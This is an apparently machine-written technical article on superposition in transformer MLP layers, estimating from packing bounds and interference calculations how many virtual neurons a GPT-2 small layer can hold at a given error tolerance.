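# Superposition in MLP layers: how many virtual neurons a layer can hold for a given tolerance of interference

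## Features, neurons and what superposition claims

Superposition is a way for a neural network layer to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property gets its own direction in the space of the layer's activations. Since there are more directions than dimensions, some of them overlap, and reading one property picks up a little of the others. The idea matters most for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because few neurons in those layers have a single meaning that a person can state. If superposition is the reason, an MLP layer behaves like a larger layer with a separate neuron for each property, and the question is how many of these "virtual neurons" it can hold for a given amount of error.

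Interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a complete list of a network's features would make it far easier to show that the network lacks some harmful mechanism. Researchers want to know how many virtual neurons a layer can hold because they need some idea of how long such a list should be before they can call it complete.

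### One layer, two widths

The running example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, list its sizes: 12 blocks, each with an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The residual stream is the running vector (one for each word or word fragment of the text) that every layer reads from and adds to. They write the MLP layer as

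MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

and it works in three steps.

1. The layer takes the 768 numbers of the stream, after a normalization, and multiplies them by W_in, which has 3,072 rows. Each row acts as a template, and each of the 3,072 results measures how well the stream matches one template. The layer then adds a constant, the bias, to each result.
2. It applies a nonlinear function σ to each result separately. GPT-2 uses the GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones almost to zero. (Much of the theory uses a simpler relative, the ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero.) The 3,072 outputs of this step are the neurons.
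3. It multiplies the neurons by W_out, which has 768 rows, and adds the result and a last bias to the stream.

Step 2 is what makes the extra neurons worth having. Without it the two matrices would multiply out to a single 768-by-768 matrix.

So n, the width of the space, could be 3,072 or 768. Virtual neurons belong to the 3,072-dimensional space, where the nonlinearity acts. But the layer's output goes into the 768-dimensional stream through W_out, which maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Two activation patterns that differ only within that subspace have the same effect on every later layer. Even an MLP layer with one feature per neuron and all 3,072 neurons in use would have to write 3,072 features into 768 dimensions.

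In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) already described the stream as a bottleneck for this reason. A single MLP layer typically has four neurons per stream dimension, and the ratio grows as layers are added. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons in total, or 48 for each dimension of the stream they share. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the model's behavior if the matrices that touch it are rotated to match. The neuron space lacks this symmetry because σ acts on each neuron separately and so singles out the neurons' axes.

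### Features as directions

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage and colleagues considered three more exact definitions and loosely settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition is slightly circular, as they admitted, but it makes "virtual neuron" a natural phrase. Another option was to count any function of the input as a feature, but then a mixture of "cat" and "car" would be as good a feature as "cat" alone. The remaining option was to count only properties that people understand, which would exclude any chemical structure that a protein-folding network may represent but no chemist has noticed.

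The next assumption concerns how a network represents features. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, a fixed vector, and the activations are approximately the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m

Here m is the number of features, and fᵢ is zero when feature i is absent. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear, so a feature can be a very complicated function of the text. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument for the hypothesis is that a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. The hypothesis probably doesn't hold everywhere.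 *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

A readout is any procedure that recovers a feature's value from the activations. The simplest one projects the activations onto the feature's own direction. If all directions have length one, this gives

wᵢ·a = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

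The first term is the signal, and the other terms are interference. Each interference term is the value of another feature multiplied by the overlap ε, which is the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions. Perpendicular directions have zero overlap and don't interfere, but an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates superposition with five features in two dimensions, their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbors are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is 0.31, and when two neighbors are both active at value 1, each reads as 1.31. Features that are not neighbors interfere much more, because they are 144 degrees apart and their overlap is −0.81. When two of them are both active at value 1, each reads as 0.19.

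Such an arrangement is usable only because features are sparse. If each of the m features is active with probability p, then on average k = pm are active at once, and if k is small the sum above has few nonzero terms. Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example, since a language model may know of a researcher with a modest public presence, whose name presumably appears less than once in a million tokens.

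### The hypothesis, and the virtual neuron

The 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues traces the idea of superposition to earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a superposition of the vectors for each sense, and by Goh, who explored the same idea in other kinds of embedding. Meanwhile, people studying individual neurons kept finding "polysemantic" ones, which respond to several unrelated things, and began to suspect that the combined activity of other neurons determines which meaning applies.

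In the 2022 paper, the superposition hypothesis is that a network represents its features as almost perpendicular directions in the space of neuron outputs, with more features than neurons. Any active feature then looks like slight activity of many others. When features are sparse, the harm from this noise can be smaller than the benefit of representing more of them, because sparse features are seldom active together and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of noise. The paper supported this with small networks trained on synthetic data, some of which stored features this way.

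It also offered the picture behind the counting question, in which the real network is a noisy simulation of a much larger one that does the same job with one neuron for every feature and no interference. Only a few of the larger network's neurons are active on any input. Each of them is a virtual neuron of the real network, so a layer that represents m features in this way has m virtual neurons. (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*, by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), uses the phrase in nearly the same sense, for a count computed from an entropy.) If this picture is right, then k ≪ n ≪ m, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* adds that the possible patterns of active features far outnumber the features themselves. For an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, that would mean far more than 3,072 features, with far fewer than 3,072 active at any moment.

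It is unsettled whether large language models work like this. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in them as a hypothesis.

### Two features on one number

The smallest example fits in a few lines, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, solve it exactly. Take two features, f₁ and f₂. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer has a single dimension, so n = 1 and m = 2, and it stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1:

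h = f₁ − f₂

The overlap is −1, the largest in size that two directions can have. We can read the features back with a ReLU, taking ReLU(h) as the value of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as the value of f₂. If neither feature is active, h = 0 and both readings are correctly 0. If only the first is active, h = 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is also correct because the ReLU sets the negative interference to 0. The case with only the second active is symmetric. If both are active, they cancel, so h = 0 and both readings are wrongly 0. No other readout could fix this, because the layer is in the same state as when neither feature is active.

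Both features are active with probability p², and each reading is then off by 1, so the mean squared error per feature is p². The natural comparison is the variance of the feature itself, p(1 − p), which is the error one would make by always guessing the average. The share of variance that the reading explains, R², is therefore

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

and it approaches 1 as p falls.

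A linear readout can only scale h and add a constant, and the best one for f₁ is p + h/2. It can't treat positive and negative values of h differently, so for rare features it gives about ½ when the first feature is active and about −½ when the second one is. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is twice that, so their squared correlation is ½, which is the highest R² a linear readout can reach for any p.

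| p | ReLU readout: squared error | ReLU readout: R² | Best linear readout: squared error | Best linear readout: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.889 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.00495 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The linear readout is better than the ReLU for features active more than a third of the time. The ReLU is better for less frequent features, and its advantage quickly becomes large as they get rarer.

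Is it worth storing the second feature at all? The alternative is to give the whole dimension to f₁ and always guess 0 for f₂, for a total error of p. Sharing the dimension costs p² for each feature, or 2p² in total, which is less whenever p is below ½. (Always guessing the average of f₂ is a somewhat better fallback, and against that one the sharing pays only below ⅓.)

If we accept leaving a tenth of the variance unexplained, this one-dimensional layer holds two features with the ReLU readout, provided that p is at most 1/11. With a linear readout, the −1 code does not hold even one feature at that tolerance, however rare the features are.

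We can also state the tolerance as a variance s² relative to a signal of size one, which is convenient when many small interferences add up. If we read h directly as the value of f₁, with no ReLU or rescaling, the interference is −f₂, which has variance p(1 − p). At p = 0.01 this is 0.0099, which is within a tolerance of s² = 0.01. But f₁ has the same variance, so if we instead measure interference relative to the variance of the feature, the noise is as large as what we want to read. For rare features, the same readout can therefore pass one standard and fail the other, so a count of virtual neurons means little until we know which standard it uses.

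### Neurons with several meanings are not enough

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, as a second small example from Shi and colleagues shows. If a layer stores two features in two neurons, one each, the feature directions lie along the neuron axes. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so someone who inspects the neurons one at a time will find them all polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so their overlap is still zero, and rotating back recovers both values exactly. The layer has no superposition because it holds only two features in two dimensions. In a layer of any size, every neuron can take part in representing every feature even when there are no more features than dimensions.

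The converse does hold, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without reference to neurons. Under their definition, features are in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with that of at least one other, and if a single readout can recover all of them to within a stated tolerance. The second condition is needed because a space can contain any number of overlapping directions, whether or not the features' values can be read from them.

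Data on individual neurons in GPT-2 small don't establish whether the model uses superposition. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in every copy. By their threshold, 4.16% of the neurons qualified, and in their experiments these universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. For most of the others, the input to the nonlinearity roughly followed a bell curve, as expected from a sum of many unrelated contributions. Superposition would produce such a curve, but so would a rotation of a few thousand perpendicular features. Extracting interpretable directions with a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary) doesn't settle the question either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out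 that methods of this family can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Why there is no single number

Elhage and colleagues list "How many features should we expect to be stored in superposition?" as an open question, but it has no answer in that form. At a fixed width, the one-dimensional example held two features or none, depending on p, the readout and the tolerance. The readout matters even more in wider layers. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k², whereas a sparse-optimization procedure can work with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. They also distinguish seven quantities that this literature calls capacity. Two papers can therefore give very different capacities for the same 3,072 neurons and both be correct.

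In the example above, the layer only stored features, and the question was whether their values could be recovered. An MLP layer also computes new features, such as "French and about law" from "French" and "about law". Storing a feature requires a readable direction for it, while computing one requires neurons whose activation functions bend at the right place for that feature. Those neurons also serve other features, so interference passes through the nonlinearity along with the signal.

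## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer

Before considering computation or active features, we can ask how many directions fit in an n-dimensional space if no two may overlap by more than ε. At ε = 0, at most n fit. For a fixed ε above zero, the number grows exponentially with n, which is why people usually think a layer could hold far more features than neurons. But the exponent contains ε², so at the widths of GPT-2 small, a modest increase in ε turns a few thousand directions into trillions.

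### Directions drawn at random

An easy way to get small overlaps is to draw the directions at random. Flip n coins for each direction and set its entries to +1/√n or −1/√n accordingly, which makes its length exactly one. The overlap of two such directions is then an average of n random signs. Its expected value is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√n, or 0.018 for the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 small layer and 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent terms strays from its expected value, gives

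P(|wᵢ·wⱼ| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−nε²/2).

The same bound holds for directions drawn uniformly from all unit vectors.

A set of m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above the limit is less than m²·exp(−nε²/2). If m is at most exp(nε²/4), this is less than one, and some draw must have no such pair. So about exp(nε²/4) directions fit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use this argument in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to show that a layer has room for exponentially many features.

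For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 7.68 and the count is about 2,200 directions. Doubling ε to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and raises the count to about 2 × 10¹³.

The first of these numbers is below 3,072, even though the layer has 3,072 neurons whose axes don't overlap at all. The formula gives the number of directions that one random draw can guarantee, which may be far below the maximum, because a single bad pair is enough to make the whole draw fail. If we draw 30,720 directions instead, they form 472 million pairs, of which we should expect at most about 200 to overlap by more than 0.1. Removing one direction from each bad pair would leave more than 30,500.

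Choosing the directions one at a time improves the bound further, doubling its exponent. Each chosen direction rules out at most a fraction 2·exp(−nε²/2) of all possible directions, so we can keep adding directions until the set has at least ½·exp(nε²/2) of them. Coding theorists call this the Gilbert–Varshamov argument.

| Largest allowed overlap ε | One random draw, n = 3,072 | One random draw, n = 768 | One at a time, n = 3,072 | One at a time, n = 768 |
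|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 7 | 2.3 million | 23 |
| 0.15 | 32 million | 75 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2,800 |
| 0.2 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2,200 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 million |
| 0.3 | 10³⁰ | 32 million | 5 × 10⁵⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

Both formulas depend on n and ε only through nε², so they guarantee the same number of directions in a space with a quarter of the dimensions if we allow twice the overlap. The figures for the stream at ε = 0.2 are therefore the same as those for the neurons at ε = 0.1. At the same ε, the stream has room for far fewer directions than the neurons. At ε = 0.1, neither method guarantees as many directions in the stream as its 768 axes already provide.

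### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma adds

Discussions of superposition often cite the 1984 Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the exponential count. The lemma is about compressing data. Any m points, in any number of dimensions, can be mapped into n dimensions so that every squared distance between them changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, as long as n is at least a constant times (log m)/ε².

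The lemma gives nearly perpendicular directions when it is applied to m perpendicular unit vectors together with the origin. Each vector is at squared distance 1 from the origin and 2 from every other vector. The inner product of two vectors u and v is half of |u|² + |v|² − |u − v|², so after the points are mapped to fewer dimensions, it is within 2ε of zero. The m vectors are then nearly perpendicular in far fewer than m dimensions. The usual proof of the lemma projects the points onto a random subspace, so the mechanism is the same as in the random draw.

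For a particular layer, the lemma is less useful than the direct calculation because it doesn't specify the constant in the exponent. With 3,072 neurons and ε = 0.1, doubling the exponent raises the number of directions from 2,200 to millions. Garg and colleagues call the lemma only "suggestive" for superposition.

The sharp bounds for the lemma cover every possible set of points, so they can overstate the dimension needed for directions that only have to be nearly perpendicular when ε is very small. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that some sets of points need a dimension of order log m/ε², for almost all relevant values of ε. Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, extended the lower bound to smaller ε, where it becomes log(2 + ε²m)/ε². Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension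 Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, showed that this many dimensions also suffice, up to a constant factor, and that a linear map can do the compression. Nearly perpendicular directions are an easier case than the sets in Larsen and Nelson's proof, which contain perpendicular vectors plus many scaled sums of them. For those sets, it must still be possible to tell from the compressed points which vectors went into which sum.

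Larsen and Nelson point to constructions from Reed–Solomon codes, which are error-correcting codes built from polynomials. One of these fits the running example well.

1. Arrange 2,809 of the 3,072 neurons in 53 groups of 53.
2. Take a polynomial of degree at most 5, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 52, and calculate with remainders after division by 53. Its value at 0 picks one neuron from the first group, its value at 1 picks one from the second, and so on.
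3. Give the 53 chosen neurons the entry 1/√53 and all others zero. The result is a direction of length one.

Two different polynomials of this kind agree in at most 5 places, so the overlap of their directions is at most 5/53, or 0.094. There are 53⁶ of these polynomials, about 22 billion, so the neuron space of one GPT-2 small layer has room for at least that many directions at an allowed overlap of 0.1. This is ten million times as many as the single random draw guarantees.

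A network whose directions pack better than random ones would therefore not contradict any theorem. Some people claim that trained embeddings pack better than the lemma predicts, which can only be checked by measuring the weights.

### Upper limits

So far we have only lower limits on the number of directions. To find an upper limit, we can use the Gram matrix, an m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap of directions i and j. The matrix has ones on its diagonal. Its rank is at most n because the directions are vectors in n dimensions, so at most n of its m eigenvalues are nonzero.

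The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is m. Since at most n of them are nonzero, the sum of their squares is smallest when n of them equal m/n, and so it is at least n·(m/n)² = m²/n. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries in the table. The diagonal contributes m to it, so the rest must satisfy

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ m²/n − m = m(m − n)/n, summed over all i ≠ j.

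This is the total-overlap bound. There are m(m − 1) terms in the sum, and the largest is at least as big as their average. Hence some pair of directions must have an overlap of at least

√((m − n)/(n(m − 1))),

which is the Welch bound. With ten times as many features as neurons (n = 3,072, m = 30,720) it comes to 0.0171. For 3,072 directions in the 768-dimensional stream it is 0.031.

The Welch bound also limits the number of directions for a given ε. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, state that fewer than 2n directions fit if ε is at most 1/√(2n). In the neuron space this threshold is 0.0128, so a layer that allowed no larger overlap would hold fewer than 6,144 features. The bound never rises above 1/√n, however many directions there are, so once ε reaches that value, 0.018 in the neuron space, it no longer limits the number of directions.

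Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, gets past this point by raising every entry of the table to a power r. The ones on the diagonal stay ones, while the other entries shrink from at most ε to at most εʳ. The rank goes up, but to no more than the number of ways to choose r items from n kinds with repetition. For a suitable r the shrinking outweighs the growth in rank, and the eigenvalue argument works again on the new table. The result, for ε between 1/√m and ½, is

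n ≥ c·log m/(ε²·log(1/ε)),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n, m or ε. In terms of the number of directions, m is at most exp(C·nε²·log(1/ε)) for another constant C.

The upper limit therefore has almost the same form as the random count. Both are exponential in nε², but they differ by constants and by the factor log(1/ε), which is 2.3 at ε = 0.1. According to Alon, the main open problem about the bound is whether that factor is necessary when m is much larger than 1/ε. He notes that it can't be dropped at ε = 1/√m.

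The bound is very loose for a real layer. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the version using plain powers excludes only sets of more than about 10¹⁶⁴ directions. Alon obtains a better constant by using Chebyshev polynomials instead of powers, but the gap to the known constructions remains enormous. The bound does show that exponential growth needs a tolerance well above 1/√n. The neuron space has room for fewer than 6,144 directions at an overlap of 0.0128 and at least 22 billion at 0.1, so "nearly perpendicular" is too vague to use without a numerical tolerance.

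### Arrangement hardly changes the total

The sum of squared overlaps is often a more relevant measure of interference than the largest overlap, because many small overlaps can interfere with a feature as much as one large one. The total-overlap bound is a useful guide to this sum because random directions nearly reach it.

Dividing the bound by the number of features shows that each feature's total squared overlap with all the others averages at least (m − n)/n, or m/n − 1. For random directions, the expected squared overlap of a pair is 1/n, so each feature's expected total is (m − 1)/n, just below m/n. With ten times as many features as dimensions (m = 10n), the average total is 9 in the best possible arrangement and about 10 for random directions, so optimizing the arrangement can reduce the average squared overlap by at most a tenth.

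The saving is about 1 whatever the number of features, so its relative size shrinks as the layer gets more crowded:

| Features per dimension, m/n | Best arrangement: total per feature | Random directions: total per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 |

Arranging the directions well can halve the total interference when there are two features per dimension, but reduces it by only one percent when there are a hundred. The row for four features per dimension corresponds to GPT-2 small, where each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream they write to has dimensions. If the output directions of all the neurons in a layer had length one, their average total interference would be at least 3, however training had placed them.

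Shi and colleagues state that an arrangement must be a tight frame to reach the bound exactly. In a tight frame, the directions cover the space evenly, so their squared projections onto any axis add up to the same total. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is a tight frame, and the squares of each direction's overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, which is 5/2 − 1.

A much worse arrangement, with ten features on every neuron axis, is also a tight frame. Each feature's total squared overlap with the others is 9, the best possible for m = 10n, but the ten features on an axis have exactly the same direction and can't be told apart. Conversely, the 22 billion polynomial directions never overlap by more than 0.094, but their average squared overlap is about twice that of random directions in the same 2,809 dimensions, because they have no negative entries and so their overlaps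 are all zero or positive.

So neither a low total nor a low worst case guarantees the other. Random directions do reasonably well on both. Compared with assigning ten features to each neuron, they replace each feature's nine complete overlaps with some thirty thousand overlaps of about 0.018 each, while the total stays nearly the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the thirty thousand features are active together.

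### What packing leaves out

Counting nearly perpendicular directions gives the number of places where features could go, but a network may not be able to use them all, and usable features don't need nearly perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions are almost parallel but which a linear readout can still separate. They add the same large vector to every feature direction, and a different large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every direction used for reading. Each reading direction still responds almost only to its own feature. This works because reading and feature directions can differ and can have lengths greater than one. Garg and colleagues show that if both have lengths close to one, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

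More seriously, packing compares directions two at a time, whereas the activations are a sum of all the active ones. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −½, whose magnitude equals the Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions, so they are as well separated as three directions in a plane can be. If one feature is active with value t, projecting onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the feature values exactly for every positive t.

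If all three features are active with the same value t, their vectors cancel, as the two opposite features on one number did, so any readout gives the same output as when no feature is active. The error grows without limit as t grows.

With smaller overlaps, this problem takes more active features to appear, but it can still occur. If k features are active at value 1 and no overlap is below −ε, the squared length of their sum is at least k − k(k − 1)ε, which is positive when k is less than 1 + 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, ten features therefore cannot cancel completely, but eleven can. The eleven corners of a regular simplex, the counterpart of an equilateral triangle in ten dimensions, have pairwise overlaps of exactly −0.1, and their directions add up to zero. A random draw is very unlikely to contain such a group, but a limit on pairwise overlap alone does not exclude it.

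## How interference adds up when several features are active

When k features are active at once, each of them interferes with the reading of every other feature. For any reading direction vᵢ, Shi and colleagues split the reading of feature i into a signal and cross-talk, another word for interference:

vᵢ·a = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The simplest choice is the feature's own direction, scaled to length one, which makes the signal equal to fᵢ. The size of the cross-talk then depends mostly on whether the active features' contributions have the same sign.

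### Worst case and typical case

If no two directions overlap by more than ε and no value exceeds 1 in size, the cross-talk from k active features is at most kε. It gets that large only if all k contributions are as large as allowed and have the same sign, but a guarantee for every combination of k features has to cover this case. At ε = 0.1, five active features can shift a reading by 0.5, which is halfway between "absent" and "present".

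In the neuron space of GPT-2 small, extending such a guarantee to more active features sharply reduces the number of polynomial directions. The 22 billion directions from polynomials of degree at most 5 overlap by up to 5/53, so the error is guaranteed to stay below 0.5 only while at most five features are active. If we keep only the polynomials of degree at most 2, any two agree in at most two places, and the maximum overlap falls to 2/53. The guarantee then covers 13 active features, but only 53³ = 148,877 directions are left.

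The contributions usually have different signs and mostly cancel. Overlaps between random directions have a variance of 1/n, so k independent contributions from features of size 1 have a total variance of k/n, and the typical cross-talk is √(k/n). It grows with the square root of the number of active features, just as the typical distance from the start of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, the typical cross-talk is 0.08 with 20 active features and 0.13 with 50.

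*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of an inactive feature's reading when the entries of each direction are independent draws from a bell curve. The active directions add up to a vector whose squared length is close to k. The inactive feature's direction is independent of that vector, so for a given length, the feature's reading follows a bell curve exactly, with variance equal to the squared length divided by n. We can therefore use the bell curve to estimate how often a reading goes wrong, as long as the directions resemble random ones.

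### How many features a given average noise allows

In a trained network the directions are fixed and only the inputs vary, so we need the noise for a given set of directions. We can get it from the total-overlap bound under three assumptions. First, the directions have length one and are spread evenly, so that each feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to m/n − 1. Second, the features are active independently. Third, their values are centred on zero. Each feature is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p.

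With independent features, the variances of the contributions add up, each multiplied by a squared overlap:

variance of interference = Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² p = p(m/n − 1) = k(1/n − 1/m),

where k = pm is the average number of active features. For random directions the result is almost the same, about k/n. The counts that follow are calculations from this formula, not measurements of any model.

Suppose first that k stays fixed while m grows. The directions become more crowded but each feature becomes rarer, and these effects nearly cancel, so the variance never exceeds k/n. Average noise therefore doesn't limit the number of features in this case. With n = 3,072 and a tolerance of s² = 0.05, up to 153 features can be active at once, whether the layer holds ten thousand or ten billion.

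If instead p stays fixed, every additional feature also adds activity. Requiring p(m/n − 1) ≤ s² gives

m ≤ n(1 + s²/p).

With n = 3,072, p = 0.001 and s² = 0.05, the limit is 3,072 × 51, or about 157,000 features, of which about 157 are active at a time. The 768 dimensions of the residual stream would hold about 39,000 by the same standard. The limit is very sensitive to p:

| Tolerance s² | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
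|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,100 | 34,000 | 310,000 |
| 0.05 | 18,000 | 157,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 34,000 | 310,000 | 3.1 million |

Real features differ in frequency. For random directions, interference depends only on the sum of these frequencies, which equals the average number of active features. A tolerance of 0.05 in 3,072 neurons therefore allows about 154 active features on average. The layer could reach that average with 154,000 features that are each active once in a thousand tokens, or with 154 million that are each active once in a million. The number of features the layer can hold therefore depends mostly on how many very rare ones we include, and estimates of k and p for real models affect it more than the geometry does.

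The centring assumption is fairly harmless. Features that are 0 or 1 have a variance of p(1 − p) and shift each reading by a constant, which a bias can subtract. The independence assumption matters more. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Their interference helps a readout recognize the usual combination but makes it harder to recognize an unusual one such as "Christmas in July". If many features that occur together overlap with feature i with the same sign, their contributions no longer cancel and the noise moves toward the worst case. Shi and colleagues note that training can also use correlations to reduce noise, by giving opposite directions to features that rarely occur together.

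### Why the average is a weak standard

A noise variance of 0.05 is 50 times the variance of a feature that is active once in a thousand tokens, so a linear readout does badly if we judge it by R². Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features of equal variance, no linear readout can explain more than n/m of the variance on average, whatever the directions. With n = 3,072 neurons and m = 157,000 features, that is about 2%. For evenly spread directions, the best linear readout is the plain projection divided by 51. An active feature then reads about 0.02, because keeping the readout close to zero on nearly all tokens minimizes the squared error.

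The plain projection gives 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't, give or take 0.22 in both cases. A nonlinear step that ignores small values can use this difference to tell the two cases apart, so the count of 157,000 matters only if such a step follows.

A threshold of 0.5 is 2.2 standard deviations above zero, and under a normal distribution, 1.3% of inactive readings exceed it. Out of nearly 157,000 inactive features, about 2,000 would therefore appear active on each input, compared with 157 that are active. A later layer could tolerate these errors if it averaged over many features, but not if it had to use each one individually.

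### When no inactive feature may be misread

A stricter demand is that no inactive feature reads above a threshold t. With directions made of random signs, the reading of an inactive feature is a sum of kn random signs divided by n, if the k active features have value 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(reading > t) ≤ exp(−nt²/2k).

The expected number of such misreadings is less than m times this, and so less than one if

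m ≤ exp(nt²/2k).

This limits m even when k is fixed, although the limit grows exponentially with n/k. At t = 0.5 and k = 20, the exponent is 19.2 and 3,072 neurons can hold about 220 million features. Raising k to 50 lowers the exponent to 7.68 and cuts the count by a factor of about 100,000, to about 2,200 features, which is fewer than the number of neurons.

Vompa proves a version that also covers errors on active features and lets us choose the failure probability δ. For any set of k features fixed before we draw the directions, a width of 2k·ln(2m/δ)/t² is enough to keep every reading within t of its true value with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, or one failure in a hundred inputs, the layer can hold 1.1 million features at k = 20 instead of the 220 million above.

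The figure for k = 50 is too pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality overstates how often large errors occur. A bell-curve estimate gives about 22,000 features at the same threshold. Vompa compared such estimates with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting, and found that the two agreed closely when failures were rare.

The other reason is that 0.5 is the wrong place for the threshold. There are far more inactive features than active ones, so there are far more chances of a false alarm than of a miss, and the threshold should be closer to 1. Li and colleagues calculate the width needed with the best common threshold as

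n = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

They also show that, well below this width, any rule that reads each feature using only that feature's own direction makes more errors as k grows. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k, but at k = 50 it gives a capacity of about 330,000 features for 3,072 neurons with the threshold at 0.64, fifteen times the capacity with the threshold at 0.5.

### Linsefors's estimate

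A similar limit appeared earlier in a forum post, by a less careful route. Linsefors (2024), in *Some costs of superposition*, took the typical overlap of two feature directions to be √(8 ln m/n), a figure derived from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. She let the contributions add up like a random walk and required the total to stay below 1, which gives

k < n/(8 ln m).

With 157,000 features in 3,072 neurons, this allows 32 active features. The post also points out a second cost. If noise grows with the largest value that a feature can take, the network can only distinguish about as many levels of activation as that largest value divided by the noise, or √(n/(8k ln m)) by her formula. Superposed features would then behave more like on/off switches than like precise numbers. (She guessed that this is why networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic so well.)

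Commenters found a mistake in the first step. The typical overlap of two random directions is 1/√n, without the factor √(8 ln m), and removing that factor changes the limit to k < n. In the running example, Linsefors's figure for the typical overlap is 0.18, about ten times the true one. Another commenter tried the formula on 100 features in 100 neurons and got a limit of 2.7 active features, even though all 100 could be active if their directions were perpendicular. Linsefors replied that the lemma describes the worst pair in a good arrangement, that she had assumed the typical pair to be of the same order, and that she now thought this was wrong for large m. She had called the mathematics "very hand-wavey" from the start, and she expected the qualitative claims to still hold.

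With 20 active features, her formula allows barely more than one distinguishable activation level. Correcting the noise to √(k/n) raises this to about twelve.

Her limit on k is sounder than her derivation of it. Setting t = 0.5 in m ≤ exp(nt²/2k) and solving for k gives her limit of n/(8 ln m) exactly. The logarithm comes from the number of features that could be misread, m, not from the overlap of a typical pair. The commenters' limit, k < n, only keeps the typical noise below the signal. Near that limit, about 30% of inactive features would read above 0.5.

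### Covering every combination

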